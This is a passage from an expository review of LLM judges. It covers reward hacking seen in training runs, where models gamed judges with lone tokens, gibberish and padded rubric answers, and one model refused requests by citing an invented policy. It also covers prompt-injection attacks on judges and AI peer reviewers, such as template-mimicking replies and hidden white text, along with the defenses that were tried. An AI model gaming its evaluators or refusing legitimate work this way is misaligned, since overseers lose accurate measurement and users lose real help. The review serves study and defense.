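where r_i is the score of answer i. If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets a push of 2.47. If it accepts six of eight, each gets only 0.54. An undeserved reward on a hard question, where honest answers mostly fail, therefore counts more than four times as much as one on an easy question.

### Near-empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, discovered when a training run went wrong. The run trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with known answers, using the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply was correct.

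During training, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model's whole reply was "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and nearly all the other replies were phrases like "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these replies as correct.

To see how common this was, Zhao and colleagues tested ten such replies, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", on other judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them across five benchmarks, and the highest rate for any single reply on a single benchmark.

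| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM (Qwen2.5-7B trained to grade) | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B (retrained) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM 7B (retrained) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A judge can accept a lone colon as a correct reply even when its prompt includes the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of with the reply. When they removed the question from the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to 0%, which fits this explanation. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question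 to tell whether two differently worded answers match.

Letting judges reason step by step and taking the majority of five votes didn't reliably help. It lowered the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%.

The researchers then retrained two judges on 160,000 ordinary grading examples and 20,000 fragments labeled as wrong. Each fragment was the first sentence of a solution, which typically introduces the solution without giving it. The resulting Master-RM judges accepted almost none of the ten replies, and the 7B version agreed with people as well as GPT-4o did.

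Most of this improvement was possible without the new examples. Multi-sub RM, an existing judge with the same base model, was trained on only the 160,000 ordinary examples and already had an average rate of 1.1%. Adding the fragments mainly removed the remaining weak spots. More importantly, Zhao and colleagues report no training run against the new judges. Retraining stopped the judges from accepting the known replies, but a model trained against them would search for others.

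### Why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with several judges. In each run, a rule-based checker compared the model's final answer with the correct one. In some runs, a small language model then rechecked the answers the checker had rejected, because such checkers often reject correct answers written in an unusual format.

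With an off-the-shelf model as the second judge, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. After fine-tuning on labeled examples, the judge recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, up from 49%, and raised fewer false alarms. But after about 450 steps of training against this more accurate judge, the reward rose sharply while quality as measured by GPT-4o, the outside check, collapsed. The model being trained had started to answer with a single "{" or long strings of gibberish. Even the best checkpoint from this run scored only 55.6%.

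A third judge, xVerify-3B, outputs a verdict without writing any reasoning first. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more opportunity to influence the verdict.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) explains why static tests predict these failures poorly. Training can reinforce an error only if the model makes it and the judge rewards it. The paper therefore defines a pattern's *exposure* as how often the model writes it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.5% of answers earns 1.2, so the model will probably exploit the first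 pattern sooner.

The researchers tested this in 36 training runs with seven judges. The model exploited a flaw in 12 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of the 21 runs on hard questions where the researchers had introduced such patterns, and in none of the 12 on easy questions, as one would expect from the arithmetic of GRPO.

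Lyu and colleagues also reran two of the judges from the 2025 study. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the version without fine-tuning accepted it on 13%. On hard questions, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the other judge in one.

On its own, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the patterns used in these exploits in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers trained it to write them more often. Without this extra training, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. The study is therefore good evidence about which flaw a model will find first, but not about how often models find flaws in normal training. By contrast, the model in the run by Zhao and colleagues found its flaw without help.

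### Stronger judges and the limits of a rubric

For open-ended answers, developers often give the judge a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 76% to 83% of criteria and the strong judge on 92%.

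With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the judge all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Part of the rise may reflect real improvements running out, which would leave mostly errors among the new marks. But running out of improvements can't explain why the training reward kept climbing after the panel's score had stopped.

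With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward. The difference also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 by the end and was still improving. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only one of two required conditions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

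A stronger judge couldn't make up for flaws in the rubric itself. The panel of three models preferred the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it compared the answers without a rubric. On a 7-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

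The likely reason is that 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should mention, but listing every way it could go wrong is nearly impossible. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

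Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once. They had compared the panel with human experts on individual criteria, but its overall preferences may still differ from people's. Such a difference is unlikely to explain the drop in factual correctness, though.

### When a held-out judge falls for the same trick

A *held-out judge* checks the results of training but plays no part in it. It can reveal over-optimization if its errors differ from those of the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a case in which a held-out judge failed to reveal over-optimization.

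OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the standard of quality. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, some giving a score directly and others reasoning first. On a static test, the best judges of both types agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had an agreement score of 87.8, and an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning had 89.3.

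Most models trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell. Giving the judge a rubric written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent the decline either. These results are compatible with xVerify's good result, because xVerify only had to check answers against a known solution, and these judges had no such solution.

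When models were trained with reasoning judges, their scores from the held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, kept rising. The researchers read 100 answers from one of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it consistently refused the request, cited an invented policy that forbade it, and then praised its own refusal. The model had learned to write text that misled both the training judge and the held-out judge into giving it high scores.

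The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark with different prompts, a pairwise format and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The model's win rate in creative writing was 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. A version trained against a pairwise judge scored 86.2% on hard prompts, almost the same as OpenAI's o3.

The held-out judges were not fully independent. The training judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same developer as gpt-oss-120b. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without those reasoning examples, the scores from gpt-oss-120b fell again as training went on. The held-out judge was therefore useful as a warning only when the training judge resembled it less. A judge from another model family would be better. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses one, grading the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge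 from a different family. A person reading the outputs for a few minutes would also have noticed these refusals.

### Refreshed judges, penalties and early stopping

Another remedy is to retrain the judge during the process, using new labels on the answers that the model now writes. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve R = d(α − β log d). If k fresh judges each cover an equal part of the distance d, the formula predicts a gain of

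$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one judge to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that every new judge is as good as the first. Refreshing the judge doesn't reduce the loss through α, so ordinary noise remains.

Blocking only the flaw that someone has noticed is much less effective. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one of the patterns, and the model exploited another.

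Length penalties address one known bias, the preference for longer answers. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report of a large open model, describes a pairwise judge that lowers its confidence in long answers, and reports that this limits how much answers lengthen during training. The judge also gives no reward for invented citations or overconfident claims. However, shorter answers don't prove that over-optimization has stopped. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in methods that train directly on preference pairs, and found that it did not reduce over-optimization and might even have made it worse. Training may instead exaggerate other features that are rewarded.

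Rephrasing a model's answers is one way to check how much of its reward gain depends on their wording. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which a model trained against a judge of individual reasoning steps lost 43% of its reward gain once its answers were rephrased.

Many developers also add a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Results on how well this works differ. Gao and colleagues found that it acted like stopping earlier and gave no better quality for a given distance from the starting point. Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent the decline. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), in which a small judge graded school mathematics, found that accuracy peaked early without a penalty and that a KL penalty prevented most of the damage. These findings are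 compatible if the penalty mainly makes the model change more slowly, because a slower run looks much better after a fixed number of steps even if it would eventually reach the same decline. The paper's own method, which penalizes steep gradients, ended with higher accuracy than the KL penalty and let a weak judge match a stronger one used without regularization.

If quality rises and then falls during training, the simplest remedy is to stop at the peak, but the training reward doesn't show where the peak is. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, that reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint, even where the panel's score had peaked long before. They propose a measure that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This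 gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In every run, the measure was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's peak. But it presumably can't detect a bad rubric, because a model that had fully learned one would still get a perfect score.

Human labels can detect that. The main experiments here used a stronger model in place of people, so there is little direct evidence on how well early stopping with human labels works. The number of labels needed is easy to estimate. With 400 blind comparisons between a checkpoint and the original model, the win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. That is too imprecise to find the exact peak, but precise enough to detect a model that loses 78% of its comparisons. Each check needs a new sample, and the labels must not be used in the reward, or the model will start to optimize against them too.

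## Answers written to deceive the judge

A judge reads its instructions and the answers as one continuous text. The template marks where each answer begins and ends, but a contestant can imitate these markers because they are ordinary text. Instead of answering the question, a contestant can therefore give the judge orders or confuse it about who wrote which text. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Unlike the misleading text that models sometimes stumble on during training, it is deliberate.

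In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that encryption and digital signatures don't protect a judge from deceptive text, because the text is part of a genuine submission. Exam answers and code comments can contain such text just as easily as a chatbot's reply can.

### What the adversary knows

The adversary in that study controls only its own answer and can't change the judge's instructions or see the rival answers. The danger depends on whether the adversary knows the judge model, the prompt template and the test questions, and on how often it can query the judge.

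AlpacaEval's judge model and prompt are public, and anyone with a paid account can practice on the same model. Someone submitting a research paper usually doesn't know which model a reviewer will use, or with what prompt, and gets one attempt. In between, an adversary can practice on a substitute model, though the result may not work on the real judge. A judge that resists a phrase copied from the internet may still fail against someone who has tested hundreds of variants, so an attack's success rate means little without knowing what the attacker knew about the judge and how much they could practice.

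### One reply to every question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested an adversary that knew the template and could query the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, but hadn't seen the test questions. The adversary submitted the same irrelevant reply to every question. The table compares its results with those of the best verified models of the time.

| Benchmark | Fixed reply | Best verified model |
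|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers assumed, without measuring it, that human readers would give the reply a win rate of zero, which is a safe assumption for a reply that answers nothing. The length correction increased the judge's error, adding almost 10 points to the reply's win rate because it was short.

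Replies that contained only self-praise or a request to win had win rates below 1%. The successful reply imitated the structure of the judge's prompt, so the judge failed to identify which text was the contestant's. This worked in either position, so swapping the order of the answers gave no protection.

A handwritten version of the reply had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but only 2.9% with Llama 3 8B and 0.4% with Llama 3 70B. Zheng, Pang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were harder to mislead because they were worse at following instructions. After an automated search for a better version, the reply's win rate rose to about 95% with both Llama models. So a judge's resistance to one known text is weak evidence that it would resist an adversary who can search for a better one. The search against GPT-4 Turbo took a few thousand verdicts, roughly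 as many as it takes to evaluate five ordinary models on AlpacaEval, so a limit on queries would hardly have stopped it.

### Why a comparison is harder to fool

In *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024) looked for short phrases that would improve a judge's verdict on any text they were attached to. They ran separate searches for single-answer scoring and pairwise comparison. The table shows the effect of four-word phrases on FlanT5-xl, the small model used in the search.

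| Texts and criterion | Score out of 5, before and after | Average win probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50% → 51.3% |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50% → 57.1% |
| Dialogue, overall quality | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50% → 53.9% |
| Dialogue, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50% → 54.1% |

The scoring phrases also raised scores from larger models, including GPT-3.5, though less reliably when those models rated overall quality.

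A phrase added to an answer can inflate a single score just by pushing the judge toward a high number. In a comparison, the judge also sees a normal answer, and the phrase has to make the judge prefer the adversary's answer whatever the other one contains. The adversary usually doesn't know which answer the judge will see first, so a phrase that makes the judge favor the first answer gives no advantage when the order is random.

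A pairwise comparison may expose an empty answer, but this protection is partial. The fixed reply from the 2024 study won pairwise comparisons because it led the judge to disregard the real answer it was compared with. Tripathi and colleagues found pairwise verdicts easier to sway than scores, but the answers they tested had real content, so their finding may not apply to empty ones.

In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) tested newer judges. Three language models each searched for a single text that would deceive the judge on every question. Each search had seven rounds, and the models weren't given the question or the text's position. For each judge and format, the researchers ran 18 searches and tested the best text from each on 60 new questions. The table shows average success rates when the instructions and the answer were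 in one message.

| Judge | Marked correct in school mathematics | Scored at least 5 out of 10 | Beat an answer from o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 16% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71% | 21% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% | 81% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% | excluded | 2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 48% | 56% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 50% | 67% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 89% | 51% | 10% |

Pairwise comparison again looks much safer, although beating a capable model is also harder than scoring 5 out of 10. In a test with the two GPT judges, Gros and Gleave told the adversary whether its answer would appear first or second, and success rates rose only slightly. Having a real answer to compare against therefore seems to protect the judge more than hiding the order from the adversary does.

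The mathematics results are the most worrying, because those judges had the correct answer in their prompts. The averages also understate the risk, since a real adversary would use its most effective text. But the middle column probably overstates the risk, because the program that extracted the score took the first one in the judge's reply, even if the judge was only quoting the answer it was grading. Taking the last score instead is just as easy and often lowered the success rate considerably.

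Li, Xu and colleagues report that attacks on GPT-5 had an average success rate of 82.8% in single-answer grading. However, they count an attack as a success whenever the change in the judge's score is greater than the change in a separate measure of content quality. An attack that lowers measured quality and leaves the judge's score unchanged therefore counts as a success. The average effect on GPT-5 was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

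### Secret prompts and unusual-text filters

One defense is to keep the judge's real template private and publish only paraphrases. Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B as the judge. They optimized the fixed reply on four paraphrased templates, then used it on the official one, which they had not used in the optimization. The reply still achieved a length-controlled win rate of 92.1%. Paraphrasing changes the words but apparently leaves enough of the structure for the deception to work.

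PAI-Judge, a commercial Alibaba Cloud service whose prompt and defenses are secret, resisted attacks somewhat better. When Li, Xu and colleagues tested it, standard attacks barely changed its scores. But combining irrelevant padding with a search guided only by the returned scores raised one flawed answer's overall score to about 8 out of 10, although the score fluctuated as the padding grew. One answer can't show how often this would work, but it shows that keeping the prompt and defenses secret can still leave a judge vulnerable if contestants can submit repeatedly and see their scores.

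The choice of template affects how often a judge is deceived, even when the template isn't secret. Under one type of attack, the small open model Mistral 7B failed to pick the better translation 37.5% of the time with a plain template, 96.3% with the Arena-Hard template, and 14.2% with a template optimized by Li, Xu and colleagues. But OpenChat-3.5, the model they optimized it on, failed more often with their template than with the Arena-Hard template (6.1% compared with 2.1%, averaged over three attacks), although they describe theirs as consistently better than existing ones.

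Strings found by an automated search often look like gibberish, so filters for unusual text rely on perplexity. Zheng, Pang and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through all of GPT-4 Turbo's normal answers, and the handwritten reply with the 76.8% win rate also got through.

Raina and colleagues had more success, but their filter would be hard to use in practice. At best, it caught 85% of the manipulated texts, and 78.5% of the texts it flagged were manipulated. Half of the test set was manipulated, so these figures imply it also flagged about 23% of the honest texts. If only one submission in 100 were manipulated, about 96% of the flagged texts would be honest.

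Li, Xu and colleagues compared eight defenses on machine translations. The table's last column shows how many honest answers each filter or detector accepted, or how well each of the other defenses preserved the judge's normal scores. The values in the row without a defense were calculated from the published reductions.

| Defense | Attacks that still succeeded | Normal judging preserved |
|---|---|---|
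| None | 59.7% | 100% |
| Markers around the answer | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Instructions repeated after the answer | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning in the instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Structured format with reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |
| Perplexity filter, whole text | 27.7% | 43.3% |
| Perplexity filter, short passages | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Second language model as detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Words broken into unusual tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |

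The defenses that left normal judging mostly intact stopped few attacks or none. The others stopped more than half, but seriously disadvantaged honest contestants. Li, Xu and colleagues consider the second language model, used as a detector, the best compromise because it has the lowest average of attack success and lost normal judging of any defense, at 30.3%. But using no defense would score 29.9% on the same measure, so the detector is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more harm than rejecting an honest answer. Having a person review the flagged answers makes more sense than rejecting them automatically.

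Training a model to be a judge didn't generally make it harder to deceive. In the same study, attacks succeeded on average 75.5% of the time against judges with this training and 75.6% of the time against general-purpose models. Training against specific deceptive replies can work, as it did for the Master-RM judges with near-empty answers, but only for the kinds of text in the training data.

### Separating the answer from the instructions

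Developers can label parts of a prompt as coming from the system, the user or a tool, such as a search engine. OpenAI's Model Spec gives system messages the most authority and tool messages none. Gros and Gleave therefore expected a judge to be harder to deceive if it received the answer as the result of a simulated tool call. The table shows how often judges marked deceptive texts correct on the mathematics task.

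| Position of the answer | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same message as the instructions | 28% | 58% | 43% |
| User message, separate from the instructions | 43% | 66% | 57% |
| Tool message | 60% | 91% | 91% |
| User message, with a written warning | 2% | 36% | 52% |
| Tool message, with a written warning | 63% | 28% | 85% |

The tool message usually made the judge easier to deceive. Across all judges and formats, it made deception clearly easier in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly harder in only one. Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn in training to trust tool results, because search results and program outputs are usually correct. A false claim that someone has already verified the answer may then seem more credible when it comes from a tool.

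Warning the judge that the answer may try to manipulate its verdict nearly eliminated successful attacks on GPT-5.4 when the answer was in a user message, but barely helped Claude Haiku 4.5. In 42 comparisons, warnings clearly helped seven times and clearly hurt three times. They are easy enough to try, but a team has to test them on its own judge and task.

Reasoning also seems to help. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 27% of the deceptive texts in tool messages, compared with 97% without reasoning. But the adversary had optimized those texts against the judge without reasoning, so a new search might find texts that deceive the reasoning judge more often.

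### Several judges and human spot checks

A jury of different models is harder to deceive, because one text has to fool most of them. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), the strongest attack succeeded 26.8% of the time against five models with different architectures and 19.3% of the time against seven. Juries with mixed architectures resisted attacks significantly better than those with a single architecture.

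A majority vote among a jury of models, like repeated votes from one judge, helps only if most votes are right. If a text deceives each of seven judges independently 30% of the time, it deceives a majority 13% of the time. If it deceives each judge 60% of the time, the figure rises to 71%. The main threat to a jury is therefore text that deceives one model and also works on others, as the phrases from Raina and colleagues did on several other models.

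Juries of several models may be most useful against misleading content that filters miss. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that filters recognize injected instructions because they are worded like commands, whereas detecting misleading content requires checking whether several models reach consistent verdicts.

A person who reads a few answers will notice a fixed, irrelevant reply at once. Even if an adversary puts deceptive text in only 5% of its answers, a random sample of 60 will include at least one deceptive answer with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A person who checks surprising wins first would probably find one sooner. These checks work only if the person reads the same text that was given to the judge.

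### Hidden instructions in submitted papers

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, in white or microscopic text. People couldn't see them, but a program that extracted the text from the file would pass them on to the model. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained an outline of the review the authors wanted. The true number was probably higher, since authors could remove the text before making a paper public.

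One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defense because a real trap would expose the reviewer without benefiting the author, and all 18 papers contained instructions to treat them favorably. Many of the instructions had identical wording, which suggests that authors copied them from each other.

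In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four of these real instructions on 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. They also refined the text for each paper over up to three rounds. The table shows average ratings out of 10.

| AI reviewer | No hidden text | Most common real instruction | Most effective real instruction | Refined text |
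|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0 | 6.9 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

The instruction that most authors had copied was nearly useless against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but more elaborate ones worked. Telling the AI reviewer to look for hidden instructions made the attacks much less effective, though an author who expected this defense could partly get around it.

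Newer models differ widely in how often a hidden instruction raises their ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) hid the same instruction in 898 papers and measured its effect on those that had originally scored below 8. Depending on the conference, GPT-5.4 raised its rating for 7% to 13% of them and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 9% to 13%. Some of these increases may be ordinary variation between two reviews of the same paper. Three Gemini Flash models raised their ratings for 73% to 79%. GPT-5.4 is still vulnerable to other attacks, since searches against it had some success on the mathematics task.

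Publishers had no common policy when the case became public. Elsevier banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use with disclosure. According to Li, Xiong and colleagues, ICLR 2026 classified hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, and ICML 2026 adopted a two-policy system under which some reviewers may use AI tools that protect confidentiality. Lin reports that AAAI-26 added an official, unscored AI review to every paper's human reviews and left the final decisions to people.

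A technical check can catch most hidden text. Lin recommends comparing the text extracted from a file with the text that character recognition finds in an image of the page. A mismatch reveals white text. It should also reveal the doctored font used by Li, Xiong and colleagues, which shows people harmless words in place of the instruction. Giving the AI reviewer only page images should block both methods.

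These checks can't stop authors from writing visible text to please an AI reviewer. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from hiding instructions in papers to rewriting the visible text. In one study it cites, rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by an average of 0.45 points. A person checking such a paper would find nothing hidden and might not object to the rewriting.

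## Checking and correcting judge results with people and several judges

A team can correct a judge's average results without knowing why the judge makes mistakes. People label a small random sample of the comparisons, and the team uses those labels to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction. The methods below treat the human labels as correct, although people also disagree with each other.

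### Correcting a win rate with two error rates

In an invented example without ties, people label 200 comparisons between a model and a reference model. The model wins 116 and loses 84. The judge correctly identifies 99 of the wins, so its *sensitivity* is 85%, and 59 of the losses, so its *specificity* is 70%. On another 2,000 comparisons that people have not labeled, the judge gives the model a win rate of 60%.

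Some of those reported wins are real, and others are losses that the judge mistook for wins. If w is the true win rate, then

$$\text{observed} = w \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-w)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for w gives

$$w = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

In the example, this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.55, or about 55%, so the judge overrated the model by 5 points. With the same error rates, it would overrate any model with a true win rate below 67% and underrate any model above that.

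The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models and add the uncertainty that comes from estimating the two error rates:

$$\text{Var}(w) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-w)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + w^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here p is the observed win rate over n judged comparisons, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ wins, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ losses. In the example, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the true win rate could be from 43% to 66%. The uncorrected 60% has a margin of only 2 points, but that margin doesn't include error from the judge's bias.

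Adding more judge verdicts barely reduces the margin of error, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. With unlimited verdicts, the margin would still be about 10 points. Counting only the human labels would give a margin of 7 points.

When a model's true win rate is near 50%, this correction beats using the human labels alone only if the judge recognizes at least 85% of wins and 85% of losses. On Chatbot Arena votes, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

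They also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected score in that example is 0%, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. With the same judge and an observed score of 50%, their formula requires almost 900 labels.

### When the judge's errors differ between models

This method is attractive because a team could measure the two error rates once and reuse them for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid when the true win rate changes, as long as the error rates don't. Constant error rates are a doubtful assumption for judges that favor long answers or their own writing.

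Suppose models X and Y both have a true win rate of 50%. The judge has the error rates above for X, but Y writes long answers that the judge overrates, so for Y the sensitivity is 95% and the specificity only 50%. The judge's verdicts give win rates of 57.5% for X and 72.5% for Y. If the team corrects both using X's error rates, it gets 50% for X and 77% for Y. The correction divides the difference by 0.55, so it widens a false lead of 15 points to 27.

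In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this problem in real data. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected results put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. The interval for the corrected result ran from 19 to 49 points behind, so a reader would have been confident that Qwen was more accurate.

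The warning sign is a low Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

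A correction can be unreliable even when J looks reassuring. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and their J values were between 0.40 and 0.67, with no clear difference between the models. Correcting both with shared error rates still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. Shared error rates are therefore especially risky when models are close in accuracy, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard.

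### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* is usually a better use of the same human labels. It works as follows:

1. The judge compares all the answers.
2. People label a random sample of the comparisons for each model.
3. On that sample, the team subtracts the judge's win rate from the human win rate.
4. It adds the difference to the judge's win rate on the remaining comparisons.

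In the example, people chose the model in 116 of the 200 labeled comparisons (58%), while the judge chose it in 124 (62%), 99 correctly and 25 by mistake. The judge's win rate is 4 points higher than people's, so subtracting 4 points from its 60% on the other 2,000 comparisons gives a corrected win rate of 56%.

If the judge is poor, this correction can add more noise than it removes. The improved version gives the judge's verdicts a weight λ:

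$$\text{estimate} = \text{human}_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\,(\text{judge}_{\text{unlabeled}} - \text{judge}_{\text{labeled}})$$

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is the four-step version. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the human ones. Here it is about 0.52, so the estimate is 58 + 0.52 × (60 − 62) = 57%. The judge gave the model a higher win rate on the labeled sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample happened to favor the model. The method therefore lowers the human result slightly.

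| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 2 points, plus an unknown bias |
| 200 human labels alone | 58% | 7 points |
| Correction with two error rates | 55% | 11 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 56% | 7 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 57% | 6 points |

The correction with two error rates has the widest margin of error because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the human win rate. Prediction-powered inference uses both, but it requires new labels for each model. Those labels must cover a random sample of comparisons, because if people label only the hardest ones, the difference in step 3 won't apply to the rest.

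Fiedler found the weighted version the most reliable of the methods tested. In mathematics, its estimates were within about a point of the true difference. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 5. The method falls back on the human labels when a judge is nearly useless, so the biology result may only reflect labeled questions that happened to favor Gemma.

### How many labels a judge can save

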